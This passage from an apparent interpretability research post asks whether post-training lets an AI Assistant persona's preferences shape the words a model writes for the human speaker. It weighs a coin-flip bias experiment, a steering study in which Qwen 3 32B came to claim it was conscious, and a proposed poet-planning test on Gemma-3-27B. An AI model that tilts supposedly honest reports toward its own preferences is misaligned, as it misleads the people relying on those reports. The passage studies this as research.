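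An honest report of a coin flip shouldn't depend on what anyone wants, and the base model's results make it unlikely that the bias comes from how such messages usually continue. Post-training therefore seems to have given the Assistant's preferences some influence over the human's words. The experiment doesn't distinguish between three explanations for this. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have carried over to other speakers.

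The coin-flip result isn't evidence of planning either. "Heads" is the next word, and the researchers didn't look for an internal representation of anything later. The model might simply associate the harmless task with the more likely result. To show planning, a researcher would have to find activity that represents the Assistant's coming reply, then change that activity and see whether the coin lands the other way.

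This kind of influence may also have limits. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually began to claim it was conscious. They used steering to keep its replies close to those of the ordinary Assistant, but its activity along the Assistant axis during the user's messages hardly changed. At those points, the axis seemed to represent the user, independently of the persona giving the replies. However, the model was reading the user's messages rather than writing them, and other directions could still have carried the Assistant's preferences.

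In the poet test, the Assistant's preference for good verse might produce a good plan even when the model is simulating the clumsy poet. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B would help check this, provided the clumsy poet rhymes about equally often in both. If the good plan appears only in the tuned version, it probably comes from post-training and could plausibly be the Assistant's. If it is equally strong in the base version, the Assistant's preference is unlikely to explain it.
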